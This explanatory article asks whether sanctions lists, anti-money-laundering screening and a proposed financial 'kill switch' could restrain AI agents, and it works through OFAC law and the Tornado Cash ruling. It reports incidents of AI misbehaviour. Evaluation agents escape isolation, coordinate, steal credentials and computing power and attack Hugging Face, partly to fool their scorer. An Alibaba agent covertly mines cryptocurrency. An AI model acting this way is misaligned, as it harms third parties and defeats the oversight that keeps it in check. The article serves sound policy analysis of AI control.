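# Could sanctions lists and anti-money-laundering checks be used to block AI agents?

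## How do sanctions lists and money-laundering checks stop a payment?

Financial sanctions ban dealings with a state, a company or a person, and they work mostly through banks. When a government publishes a name, every bank under its jurisdiction must freeze the named party's assets and stop serving it. Anti-money-laundering rules aim to detect criminal money, and they require banks to know their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. Governments built these systems for people, companies and ships. AI agents are software that can take actions, including payments, with little or no human approval of each step, which raises the question of whether the same systems could block an agent that a government has flagged as dangerous.

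Two parts of the U.S. Treasury run these systems. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs sanctions. According to its *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), OFAC dates from December 1950, when President Truman blocked all Chinese and North Korean assets under U.S. jurisdiction after China entered the Korean War. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) runs the anti-money-laundering rules, which go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. FinCEN is also the country's financial intelligence unit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)*, so banks send it their reports of suspicious activity.

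### Putting a name on the list

Designation is a government's formal naming of a target, after which others must freeze the target's property and may not deal with it. OFAC can designate only targets that meet the criteria of a sanctions programme, which are set under a statute or a presidential order. A target may meet them through conduct, such as trafficking narcotics, or through status, such as holding a post in a certain government. Most programmes also cover anyone whom a listed person owns or controls, anyone who acts on a listed person's behalf, and anyone who gives material support to the conduct in question. For example, OFAC traces its cyber programme to an executive order of April 2015 against persons engaging in "significant malicious cyber-enabled activities". That order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as do most American sanctions.

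The names go on the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, or SDN list, which holds thousands of names and variants of names, along with particular aircraft and vessels. OFAC also keeps narrower lists, some of which bar trade in a company's securities, while others stop American banks from holding accounts for particular foreign banks. The United Nations, the European Union and the United Kingdom keep their own lists, and a bank operating in several places has to check several of them. The lists overlap a good deal, partly because many American programmes carry out UN mandates, according to *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, in the examination manual of the FFIEC, the joint council of US bank supervisors.

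US sanctions bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, everyone inside the United States, and US companies and their foreign branches. Foreigners outside the country have fewer duties, but OFAC warns that they must not cause an American person or firm to violate sanctions.

### One payment, three banks

Suppose a furniture importer in Ohio owes $40,000 to a manufacturer in Vietnam. The manufacturer's bank has no direct access to the American payment system, so it holds a dollar account at a large bank in New York. An account that one bank holds at another to make payments in a currency or country it can't access directly is called a correspondent account. The importer's bank sends the money to the New York bank, which credits the Vietnamese bank's account, and the Vietnamese bank then credits the manufacturer.

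The Ohio bank began its checks when the importer opened its account, long before this payment. It had to carry out know-your-customer checks, which establish who the customer is and, for a company, who owns it. It also had to compare the importer with OFAC's lists. Under FFIEC's manual, a bank can run this comparison just after opening an account, for instance overnight, provided that it allows no transactions beyond the initial deposit until it has the result.

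When the importer orders the transfer, the bank screens it. Screening means comparing customers and payments with designation lists before or while money moves. Software searches the lists for the names in the payment order (the importer, the manufacturer and the manufacturer's bank). According to FFIEC, a bank should check funds transfers before executing them. FFIEC also says that where the business is risky and the volume is high, the bank's software should catch close variants of a name, because the SDN list does not contain every possible spelling.

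If the manufacturer's name resembles an entry, the software raises an alert and the payment waits while an employee checks whether the match is real. OFAC rewrote its advice on this in September 2026. The employee first establishes which list produced the alert, since screening tools often include other lists, such as the FBI's most-wanted list. The employee then compares all the details in the entry (addresses, registration numbers, dates of birth, aliases) with everything the bank knows or can obtain about the party. Many alerts are false. For example, a company may share its name with a listed ship. If the details do not match, the bank may send the payment on. The bank must decide this itself, because OFAC now states that it does not confirm matches or false positives.

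The New York bank then repeats the checks, because the Ohio bank's clean result does not relieve it of its own liability. It is in a worse position to judge, since the manufacturer is not its customer and it has only the payment message and its own files to go on. If it finds nothing, it credits the Vietnamese bank.

The Vietnamese bank applies the lists that bind it under Vietnamese law. It also has a strong commercial reason to watch the American list, since it wants to keep its account in New York.

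A payment's route matters as much as the nationality of the people at either end. FFIEC gives the example of a transfer between two offshore banks that passes through a US bank. If a party to the transfer is on OFAC's list, the US bank must stop it. There is no minimum amount, according to OFAC's *If my financial institution receives a wire going to an embassy*, a page of answers for banks.

Domestic payments get lighter checks than payments going abroad. On the automated clearing house, the American network that moves payments in batches, the sending bank is responsible for checking the sender and the receiving bank for checking the receiver, and each relies on the other. If a customer has already put the batch together, the sending bank need not inspect every payment in it. When a payment goes abroad, FFIEC does not let the American bank rely on a foreign bank's screening.

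### Blocking and rejecting

Suppose the Ohio bank concludes that the manufacturer is the company on the SDN list. Because a listed party has an interest in the payment, the bank must block it and may not simply refuse the order and leave the money with the importer. Blocking means freezing the funds so that they can go neither forward nor back without a licence. The bank takes the 40,000 dollars as ordered, but puts them in a separate interest-bearing account in the United States that allows only debits authorised by OFAC. Once a US bank has received such a payment order, nobody can cancel or amend it without OFAC's permission. OFAC stresses that blocked property is frozen, not seized, so the blocked person keeps title to it but cannot use, sell or move it.

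A bank rejects a payment when the law forbids it but no blocked party has an interest in it. The bank declines to process the payment and, according to OFAC, returns it. A law-firm post, *To Reject or To Block, That is the OFAC Question*, compares two payments to the same company. If the payment is going to the company's account at a listed bank in Tehran, a US bank must block it. If it is going to the company's account at HSBC in London, in support of trade with Iran, the US bank must reject it. The trade is forbidden in both cases, but only the first payment would go through a listed party.

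A bank commits an offence if it rejects a payment that it should have blocked. TURBOFAC's *OFAC FAQ 36*, an entry in a commercial database of sanctions guidance, cites a 2007 enforcement action against Wachovia Bank for doing this with a wire transfer. The government wants such payments blocked because, if they are sent back, the target or whoever was paying it can try to send the money another way.

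Either way, the bank must report to OFAC within 10 business days and attach the supporting documents OFAC specifies, such as the payment instructions or invoices. For blocked property, it must file again by 30 September each year for as long as it holds the money. It must keep the records for 10 years after the transaction or, for blocked property, 10 years after the property is released.

OFAC can also license transactions that its rules would otherwise prohibit. A general licence is a public notice that allows anyone who meets its terms to carry out a type of transaction without applying. In April 2026, for example, OFAC issued one under the cyber programme for certain dealings with Anco Water Supply, so that drinking water could still be treated and distributed. OFAC grants a specific licence to a named applicant for a particular transaction, after reviewing the case. An importer whose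 money is in a blocked account would have to apply for a specific licence. Cases of mistaken identity have separate remedies.

### Companies that no list names

OFAC's 50 percent rule keeps a listed person from escaping the ban simply by forming a new company. The rule blocks any entity owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, by blocked persons, whether or not the entity is on the SDN list. Their shares are added together, so if two listed men each hold 25 percent of the Vietnamese manufacturer, it is blocked even though neither of them controls it.

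Screening software that looks only for listed names will miss such a company. OFAC expects a bank to investigate who owns its direct customers, but it is more lenient with intermediary banks. It would not pursue the New York bank for passing on the payment if that bank acted solely as an intermediary, had no direct relationship with the manufacturer, and neither knew nor had reason to know who owned it. If the New York bank's own files record the ownership, the bank is responsible for not having acted on it.

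So the rule extends the ban a long way on paper, but enforcing it depends on somebody knowing who the owners are. FinCEN no longer requires American companies to report their owners to it, under a final rule that took effect in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

### Why private firms enforce a government's list

The law forbids banks from dealing with a sanctions target or failing to block its property, but no law requires them to screen. OFAC tells banks that they need not use software or scan anything. Banks can largely decide for themselves how to comply.

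Banks still spend heavily on screening, mainly because they face strict liability, which means they can be liable for a breach they neither knew about nor intended. In many cases OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a firm that did not know, and had no reason to know, that it was dealing with a listed party. As of January 2025 the maximum was 377,700 dollars for each apparent violation of the emergency powers act. FFIEC's manual gives an older dollar figure but adds that the maximum can rise to twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Each payment can count as a separate violation, so a bank that processes a thousand payments for a listed customer could face a thousand violations. OFAC has 10 years to bring most such cases.

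In practice, OFAC applies the standard less strictly when it decides how to respond to a breach. It weighs whether the firm was reckless, whether the firm had a serious compliance programme and how much harm followed, and it may halve the base penalty for a firm that reports its own breach. A bank that screened its payments is still liable for a breach, because innocence is no defence, but it can expect to pay less. The bank is also liable if it hires an outside company to do the screening and that company misses a name.

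### Knowing customers and reporting suspicion

Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to run a programme of internal controls that fit the bank's risks, continuing scrutiny of customers, and independent testing. Unlike sanctions law, it does not ban dealings with named parties. Many banks use some of the same staff and software for both, but the legal requirements are separate. One anti-money-laundering rule requires banks to compare new customers with government lists of suspected terrorists, but according to FFIEC's manual, OFAC's lists do not count for that purpose. Banks check OFAC's lists because of sanctions law.

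The anti-money-laundering system mainly produces suspicious-activity reports, which financial firms file confidentially when a transaction looks criminal or has no evident lawful purpose. The federal rule, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers transactions that a customer conducts or attempts and that total at least 5,000 dollars, alone or combined. A bank must report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that someone is trying to hide its origin, or that the transaction is designed to evade the reporting rules. It must also report a transaction that makes no business sense or is out of character for the customer if it can find no reasonable explanation.

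Suppose the Ohio importer has never bought anything abroad, and its 40,000 dollars arrived in the account that morning from six strangers. No name matches any list, so sanctions law does not stop the payment, but the bank's monitoring system may still flag it. The bank has 30 days from the day it detects the facts to file a report with FinCEN, or 60 if it cannot yet identify a suspect. It must also phone the police or another authority immediately if the matter is urgent, such as a laundering scheme in progress. The bank must not tell the importer about the report, and the law protects the bank from being sued over it.

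This rule doesn't require the bank to hold the money. The bank may refuse the payment or close the account out of caution, and many would, but it can also send the 40,000 dollars to Vietnam and file its report three weeks later. Unlike a sanctions match, which stops a payment, a suspicion only leads to a report that an investigator may or may not act on.

Sanctions and money-laundering rules also set different standards of care, and the gap may soon widen. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programmes, and National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* reports that the agency acknowledged no firm can detect and report every illicit transaction. The Federal Reserve followed in July with a matching proposal, under which its supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures. Both proposals clearly move towards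 accepting that a bank with a sound programme has done its job even if it misses a launderer, whereas a bank that pays a listed party breaks the law even if its programme is sound.

According to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, FinCEN also withdrew a six-year-old proposal in November 2026. The proposal would have sharply lowered the threshold above which firms must collect and pass on identifying details for payments across the US border, and would have extended this requirement to cryptocurrency.

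### AI agents under the present rules

None of this law mentions AI agents. Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) confirmed at the end of November 2026 that OFAC has no separate sanctions regime for artificial intelligence. OFAC's existing rules apply to payments that software starts as they do to any others. No government list of AI agents had come to light by late 2026, but one could still exist, perhaps kept by an authority that sanctions lawyers seldom watch.

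The existing rules therefore apply to the operator, the person or company that deploys an AI agent and funds or authorises what it does. If the Ohio importer had used an AI agent for its purchasing, and the agent had ordered from a listed manufacturer, the importer would be as liable as if a clerk had placed the order. The Ohio bank would still have screened the names of the importer, the manufacturer and the manufacturer's bank.

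## Why would cutting off money restrain a misbehaving AI agent?

Cutting off an AI agent's money restrains it only if the agent needs money for what it is doing and the money passes through a firm that can block the payment. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Peter Denton argued in September 2025 that both conditions largely hold. Denton works in the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division, but he wrote in a personal capacity on a blog by Bank staff.

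### Denton's case for a financial kill switch

Denton starts from the difficulty of switching an agent off. An agent may run on several cloud services in several countries, so there is often no single machine to unplug. Many proposals for controlling AI would intervene earlier, by restricting the advanced chips that companies need to train large models. Chips make a good control point because few firms supply them and governments can detect, count and withhold them. But a company with a trained model can make it far more capable without many more chips, for example by giving it better instructions or connecting it to other software. Denton calls such gains "unhobbling", a term from the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

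Denton thinks access to money also removes limits on what an agent can do. An agent with money can hire people for tasks it cannot do, rent computers to run copies of itself, or buy advertising to sway opinion. He cites a 2023 case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. He expects people to routinely give agents small budgets, because Visa, Mastercard and PayPal have all announced plans to build payments into agents.

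Denton then argues that finance shares the properties that make chips controllable. Financial activity is quantifiable, since every payment has an amount that a regulator could cap. It is concentrated in a few card networks, clearing banks and messaging systems. It is detectable, because those firms see what they process, and excludable, because they can refuse to process it. If agents come to rely on firms such as Visa, Stripe (a payment processor) and SWIFT (the network that carries payment messages between banks), cutting off the agents' access could work as a "de facto 'kill switch'". Denton doesn't expect perfect enforcement and says the controls only have to make bad behaviour hard enough.

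He lists five possible tools:

1. Mandatory registration of wallets that agents control.
2. Tighter management of APIs, the interfaces through which an agent's software reaches a payment service.
3. Limits on what an agent may buy, or on how much it may spend.
4. Systems that flag an agent's unusual payments and pass them up for a decision.
5. Powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations. (This means refusing their payments, not the cyberattack of the same name.)

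Flagging unusual payments resembles what banks already do for suspicious-activity reports, and denying service resembles a sanctions designation. Spending caps have no real equivalent in sanctions law, which bans a target's payments whatever their size. The caps would also apply to agents that had done nothing wrong.

Denton calls this approach "reversible unhobbling", meaning that people give an agent a useful tool on terms that let them take it back. This is an advantage over controls on training. A developer cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) after publishing them, but a payment firm can lower an agent's spending limit and raise it again a month later. If fears about agents prove overstated, regulators could easily relax the rules.

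The result would be a two-tier financial system in which people keep their current freedom over their money and agents get restricted accounts. Banks would have to distinguish an agent's payments from a person's, and Denton accepts that this boundary will blur as people delegate more decisions. He also leaves open who would hold the powers. A central bank might control the emergency cut-off where financial stability is at risk, while consumer regulators register wallets and industry bodies set technical standards. Alternatively, a government might create a new authority to do all of this.

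### Why hubs give states power

Denton takes the political part of his argument from Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, political scientists who study how states exploit global networks. Such networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, such as large banks, telecommunications firms and cloud providers. A state with authority over a hub can watch what flows through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every cell. The state can also cut a party off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

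The New York bank that handles the furniture importer's payment is one of these hubs, and through it American rules can reach a manufacturer and a bank in Vietnam.

An agent complicates this because a hub monitors accounts. If an agent pays with its operator's card, Visa records a purchase by the operator. Visa can still decline the card, but it doesn't learn whether software or a person made the purchase. Farrell and Newman's two powers, monitoring transactions and blocking them, normally come together, but here a government might have only the power to block.

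### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tests Denton's claim that agents need money. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. In METR's view, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

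So the agents were not after money. Judging from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they also seem not to have needed any. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. For computing power, the agents used OpenAI's own machines and an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login. They stored files in a stranger's account at another company, using credentials already exposed online. They used a public dataset on Hugging Face itself to pass commands to the machines they had taken over.

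These agents even had free labour because they worked for one another, whereas Denton imagines an agent hiring people. METR found that one agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group.

Denton wrote that "AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale", but the attack is hard to reconcile with that claim. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines, and none of the steps OpenAI describes was a purchase.

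Denton could fairly answer that the attack lasted only days and that OpenAI was paying for the computers and electricity. METR estimates that its investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which gives some idea of what running such systems on a large scale costs. An agent that had left its operator's machines for good would have to pay for computing power itself or keep stealing it undetected. A lack of money would therefore probably constrain an agent that has to survive for months much more than one that needs only a weekend. It would also matter more if the agent's plan depended on physical goods or paid workers.

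Even if the agents had been spending money, nobody would have known whose payments to stop or whom to put on a sanctions list until 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents. The attack had ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face had disclosed it on 16 July. Once the connection was known, the obvious party to cut off was OpenAI, but freezing the accounts of such a large company would be a drastic way to stop one of its experiments.

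Other known losses of control look similar. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents involving software repositories, websites and government databases, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. Anthropic, a rival developer, found three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A payment block doesn't stop an agent from logging in with somebody else's password and taking what it needs.

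### Agents that spent or earned money

Agents have also misused money, though the documented cases are mostly small or accidental. Denton mentions a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent bought a dozen eggs for $31, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without asking him to confirm the purchase. To the payment network, this would have looked like a purchase he made himself.

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025), by Bill Marino of the University of Cambridge and Ari Juels of Cornell Tech, describes larger sums. It reports that an agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency and sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent an attacker about $100,000 in cryptocurrency after he fed it malicious commands. Both agents already had the money at their disposal, and they lost it through a blunder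 in the first case and a theft in the second.

Their third case is more worrying. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba discovered that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections and begun to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning coins by doing computation, without being told to. Marino and Juels explain that even an agent with a harmless goal might do this, because money helps with almost any goal and training may therefore produce systems that seek it. The case supports Denton's view that money is useful to agents, but it poses a problem for his remedy because the agent earned coins directly from computing power, without a payment that a bank could have refused.

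In the autumn of 2026, Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* described agents that had entered customer accounts and in some cases attempted transactions that broke the banks' policies. *Breaking news* (Marcus, 2026) credits the story to Axios. The description fits an agent whose owner gave it his password and asked it to pay a bill just as well as it fits an agent that broke in.

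On 18 November, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said at a press conference in Chicago that her office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents" (NDTV, *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*). Mayes named no banks and none of the other companies, and she may never bring charges. Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026) noted that nothing released by then specified what the agents had done inside the banks or mentioned any affected customers. Later that month, industry sources said that no bank had suffered an incident like the one at Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. For now, the Arizona investigation is weak evidence that agents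 have taken, or even reached, anyone's money.

Major American banks have been blocking outside agents from operating in customer accounts and making transactions. This is a rough version of Denton's cut-off. The banks did it without a government list because they refuse all outside agents, so they don't need to know which ones are dangerous. The block also stops agents that are doing just what their owners asked.

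The same banks run their own agents, including in payments. According to Hindustan Times' sources, banks limit how long these agents can work, keep passwords from them and record which systems they have used. If one misbehaved, it would already be past the controls that the bank applies to outsiders. Denton's chokepoint therefore depends on firms that are adopting the technology he wants them to police.

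### Does cryptocurrency make the cut-off pointless?

Marino and Juels think cryptocurrency removes much of the control banks provide. A bank can freeze an account because it holds the money. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so in general no single firm can freeze an account on it or reverse a payment. Accounts have cryptographic addresses instead of names, which makes it hard to tell whether a person or an agent controls one. Agents can also use smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and pay out money automatically. Usually even the author of a smart contract cannot change it later, so one set up by an agent could keep running after someone shuts the agent down.

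Some developers even run the agents themselves on decentralised networks. Marino and Juels warn that there may then be no way to identify or disable the agent. They argue that the ability to use cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, the industry's term for abilities that suggest a model could do great harm. Their main reason is that money is a step towards self-replication, since somebody has to pay for the computer a copy runs on. Some tests of self-replication already check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

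Denton anticipated this objection and replies that most meaningful economic activity, including procurement and hiring, still involves the regulated financial system. An agent that holds cryptocurrency will usually have to convert it into ordinary money, and the exchanges that do this can check their customers and turn some away. He also expects new chokepoints to form among exchanges and the issuers of stablecoins, which are coins pegged to a currency such as the dollar, because complex networks tend to develop hubs whatever their founders intended. He concedes that governments should take decentralised finance seriously.

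Both sides agree that authorities can sometimes exert control at exchanges, and that stablecoin issuers can block addresses and freeze coins. Marino and Juels doubt that this is enough. Some exchanges barely check their customers or operate from countries with no rules, and mixers such as Tornado Cash hide where coins came from. Stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though their issuers can freeze them.

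Much depends on what an agent can buy without converting its coins. If companies that rent out computing power accept cryptocurrency directly, an agent could pay for the computers it runs on without using an exchange. A payment standard called x402 already lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. This could help Denton's case as well as hurt it, because a government can order a stablecoin's issuer to freeze an address. Bitcoin has no issuer, so a government can act only through the seller or the exchange. Denton's reply is reasonable for an agent that wants to hire staff and buy equipment, but much weaker for one that needs only computers and can find a seller who doesn't check who its customers are.

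### Switching off the system instead

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would target the AI system rather than its money. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model or tool that has escaped control. According to the opinion piece on Lieu's website, leading AI companies would also have to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their advanced models. The bill would also require companies to report incidents and preserve the records.

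The power to order a shutdown fits the Hugging Face attack far better than a payment block does, because it would work on agents that spend nothing. It resembles what OpenAI eventually did when it stopped the evaluations, shut down the models involved and locked away their weights. But it would not have helped much in the first week. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time and didn't because it didn't know what they were doing, so the reporting rules might do more good than the shutdown power.

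The bill also depends on a company that still controls the system and is willing to obey. DW notes a further concern that models may one day be able to get around a kill switch. If someone has copied a model's weights and is running it abroad, an order to the original developer won't stop the copy. Payment controls might still help, because whoever is running the copy needs computing power. Unless they own the machines or have stolen access to them, they have to pay a supplier, who probably has a bank account.

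## Can a sanctions list name a piece of software?

OFAC needs legal authority to list an AI agent, or someone behind it, before banks can refuse the agent's payments because of a sanctions list. The main source of that authority, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, addresses foreign threats and foreign property, so it leaves out many of the agents that have caused trouble so far.

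### Foreign threats and foreign property

Under the act, codified as *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and a new threat requires a new declaration. The president may then block property only if a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest in it.

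Suppose a logistics company in Texas runs an agent on its own servers, and the agent begins breaking into other companies' systems. The threat comes from Texas, and the servers, the software and the bank account all belong to an American company. As the act is worded, neither condition is met, however much damage the agent does. The same is true of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Government lawyers could look for a foreign connection. The act covers "any interest", which is broad, so a customer in Canada who had paid the Texas company in advance might have an interest in that money. But this would justify blocking the customer's deposit and little else. It also wouldn't make the threat foreign, because the attacks would start on the company's own machines even if they passed through servers abroad.

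### The Tornado Cash case

In 2022 OFAC tested how far the act applies to software by listing the mixer Tornado Cash. Its developers had put it on the Ethereum blockchain in 2019 as a set of smart contracts. A user could deposit 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, in a pool with other people's coins and receive a secret key for withdrawing the same amount later to a different address. If enough people used the pool, someone reading the public ledger could not easily tell which deposit had funded which withdrawal. OFAC alleged that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion this way, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group, according to Levin, McDonald and colleagues in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*.

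Some smart contracts have an operator who can change them or take them offline. Tornado Cash's developers originally had this power over the pools, but they gave it up in 2020 in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, at least 20 contracts, including the pools, could no longer be changed or removed. The developers also set up a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which people who held a certain token could vote on some features of the service but could not change the pools.

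On 8 August 2022 OFAC designated the Tornado Cash website, 37 smart contracts and an address for donations. In November it replaced that designation with one that included 53 Ethereum addresses and described Tornado Cash as an entity organised through its DAO. OFAC claimed that North Korea's Lazarus Group had used the software, but not that North Korea owned or controlled it. The designation nevertheless barred all Americans from using the pools. Six users sued, including Tyler Almeida, who had donated to Ukraine's war effort through Tornado Cash because he feared that Russian hackers would otherwise trace the gift to him.

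The users argued that Tornado Cash was not a foreign national or person, that the permanent contracts were not property, and that Tornado Cash had no interest in them. The trial judge rejected all three arguments. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed his decision on the second argument alone. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) reasoned that property, in its ordinary meaning, is something someone can own. An owner has at least some control over a thing and can usually keep others away from it. Nobody could change the contracts, remove them or stop anyone from using them, so even the North Korean hackers could withdraw their coins while the sanctions were in force.

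OFAC's fallback argument relied on its regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". The trial judge had accepted that the pools were a kind of contract and compared them to a vending machine, which offers the same deal to anyone who puts in money. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. The pools had no such owner, so a user had nobody to make a contract with. He also held that the pools were not a service, because a service takes human effort and the pools were only a tool for providing one.

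This reasoning applies only to contracts that nobody can change. Willett noted that developers who still control a contract could disconnect it to comply with sanctions. Levin and colleagues think OFAC may still have power over such contracts. Willett took no position on whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could designate, or on whether it had an "interest" in the pools.

On 21 March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list, citing the "novel legal and policy issues" raised by sanctions in a changing technological environment (Steptoe, *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*). Government lawyers told the trial court that the case was now moot (U.S. Department of Justice, *Notice*, 2025). The users still wanted a ruling, because without one the Treasury could list Tornado Cash again. In April the judge permanently barred the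 Treasury from enforcing the old sanctions (Keely, *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*, 2025).

Coin Center, a cryptocurrency think tank, lost a similar case at trial and appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which might have disagreed with the Fifth Circuit. The two sides agreed to end that appeal in July 2025, according to The Block's *US Appeals Court allows battle over Tornado Cash sanctions to come to* (2025). The Fifth Circuit's ruling binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but opponents of a new listing could choose to sue there. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a commentary named after the case, Levy expects Bitcoin's supporters to sue there if OFAC ever tries to ban Bitcoin.

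### An agent that its operator hosts

Suppose a company outside the United States runs an agent on its own machines and can change it or switch it off. The company's copy of the software, its servers and the money in the agent's wallet are all property that belongs to a foreign national. The Tornado Cash ruling would therefore not stop OFAC from blocking them, though in practice OFAC can block only what comes within American jurisdiction, such as a dollar payment passing through New York.

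OFAC would list the company, since the agent is legally its property. Listing the agent in its own name would raise the question Willett left open of what counts as an entity. With Tornado Cash, OFAC could at least point to a group of people who voted on how to run it, but a single agent has no members. The 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face looked more like an organisation, since some of them assigned work to others, but to treat them as one, a court would have to accept that an organisation can exist without any people in it.

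If the operator is American, as in the Texas example, the case fails earlier because, although the software is plainly property, no foreign national has an interest in it.

### An agent on rented servers

A foreign operator might instead rent computers from an American cloud company. The rental contract, the stored files and any prepaid balance would be property that an American firm holds for a foreigner, so OFAC could block them without showing that the agent itself is property. Once OFAC designated the operator, the cloud company would have to stop serving it, and the agent would lose the machines it runs on. That would restrain the agent much more directly than a refused payment.

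The operator could move to a cloud company in another country, perhaps within hours. American sanctions would then apply only if the new arrangement involved an American firm, a dollar payment or some other link to the United States.

An exception in the act might also protect some dealings with a listed operator. The president may not use the act to regulate imports or exports of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. The act's examples include films, CD-ROMs and news feeds. An American who downloads a free model published by a listed foreigner could argue that the model's weights are informational material. That argument would be much weaker for an American who pays the foreigner to have an agent do a job, because the payment is for a service.

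### A copied model that nobody admits to controlling

The hardest case is a copied model that nobody admits to running. At first sight, it resembles the Tornado Cash pools, because the original developer can't recall it or stop others from using it. Levy argues that Bitcoin is not property under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning because nobody controls the network or can exclude anyone from it. A lawyer could try the same argument for a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

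The argument that software can't be owned probably wouldn't work for a particular running copy of a model. The pools exist on a blockchain that no single participant can edit, whereas a copied model runs on particular machines, and whoever controls a machine can delete the copy on it. Someone can own that copy even if investigators can't find the owner, just as a stolen car remains property when nobody knows who has it.

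OFAC would still have to establish a foreign interest, though it might not need the operators' full names. The SDN list includes the Lazarus Group, a hacking group, so a target doesn't need to be a registered company. But investigators would need some evidence, perhaps from payments for servers, that the people running the copy were foreign.

If the agent had escaped and really had no operator, a search for foreign interests could have an absurd result, because the foreigners with the clearest interest in the property could be the agent's victims. The model might belong to an American developer, the computers to the companies the agent had hacked, and the coins to whomever it had stolen them from.

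An escaped agent might also put its money in a smart contract that nobody can change, as Marino and Juels warned. The Fifth Circuit's ruling would then apply almost exactly, so OFAC could not block the contract itself. It might still be able to block coins after they left the contract, if it could show that a listed person had an interest in them.

### Listing the operator under the cyber order

Executive Order 13694, which underlies OFAC's cyber programme, is the obvious tool to use against agents that break into computer systems. It covers attacks that come from abroad or that people abroad direct (White House, 2015). OFAC could use it against a foreign operator whose agent had broken into a hospital's network, and would not have to decide any new question about AI to do so.

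In 2025, President Biden removed the order's requirement that an attack be "significant", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration*, so less serious attacks can now lead to sanctions. Later that year, President Trump's *Executive Order 14306* (White House, 2025) changed "any person" to "any foreign person" in two of the clauses that define whom the Treasury can sanction, so those clauses cannot now be used against an American operator. Jackson's *Trump Guts Biden-Era Cyber Order, Ends Sanctions for Domestic Hackers* (2025) reports that the stated aim of this change was to prevent "misuse against domestic political opponents".

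The order covers foreigners who are "responsible for" an attack or "directly or indirectly" engaged in one. A foreign operator who tells an agent to steal passwords clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the order covers an operator who asked for a market report and whose agent broke into a database to get the data. OFAC could say that the operator was responsible for the agent, but the operator could reasonably argue that this stretches the word "responsible" too far.

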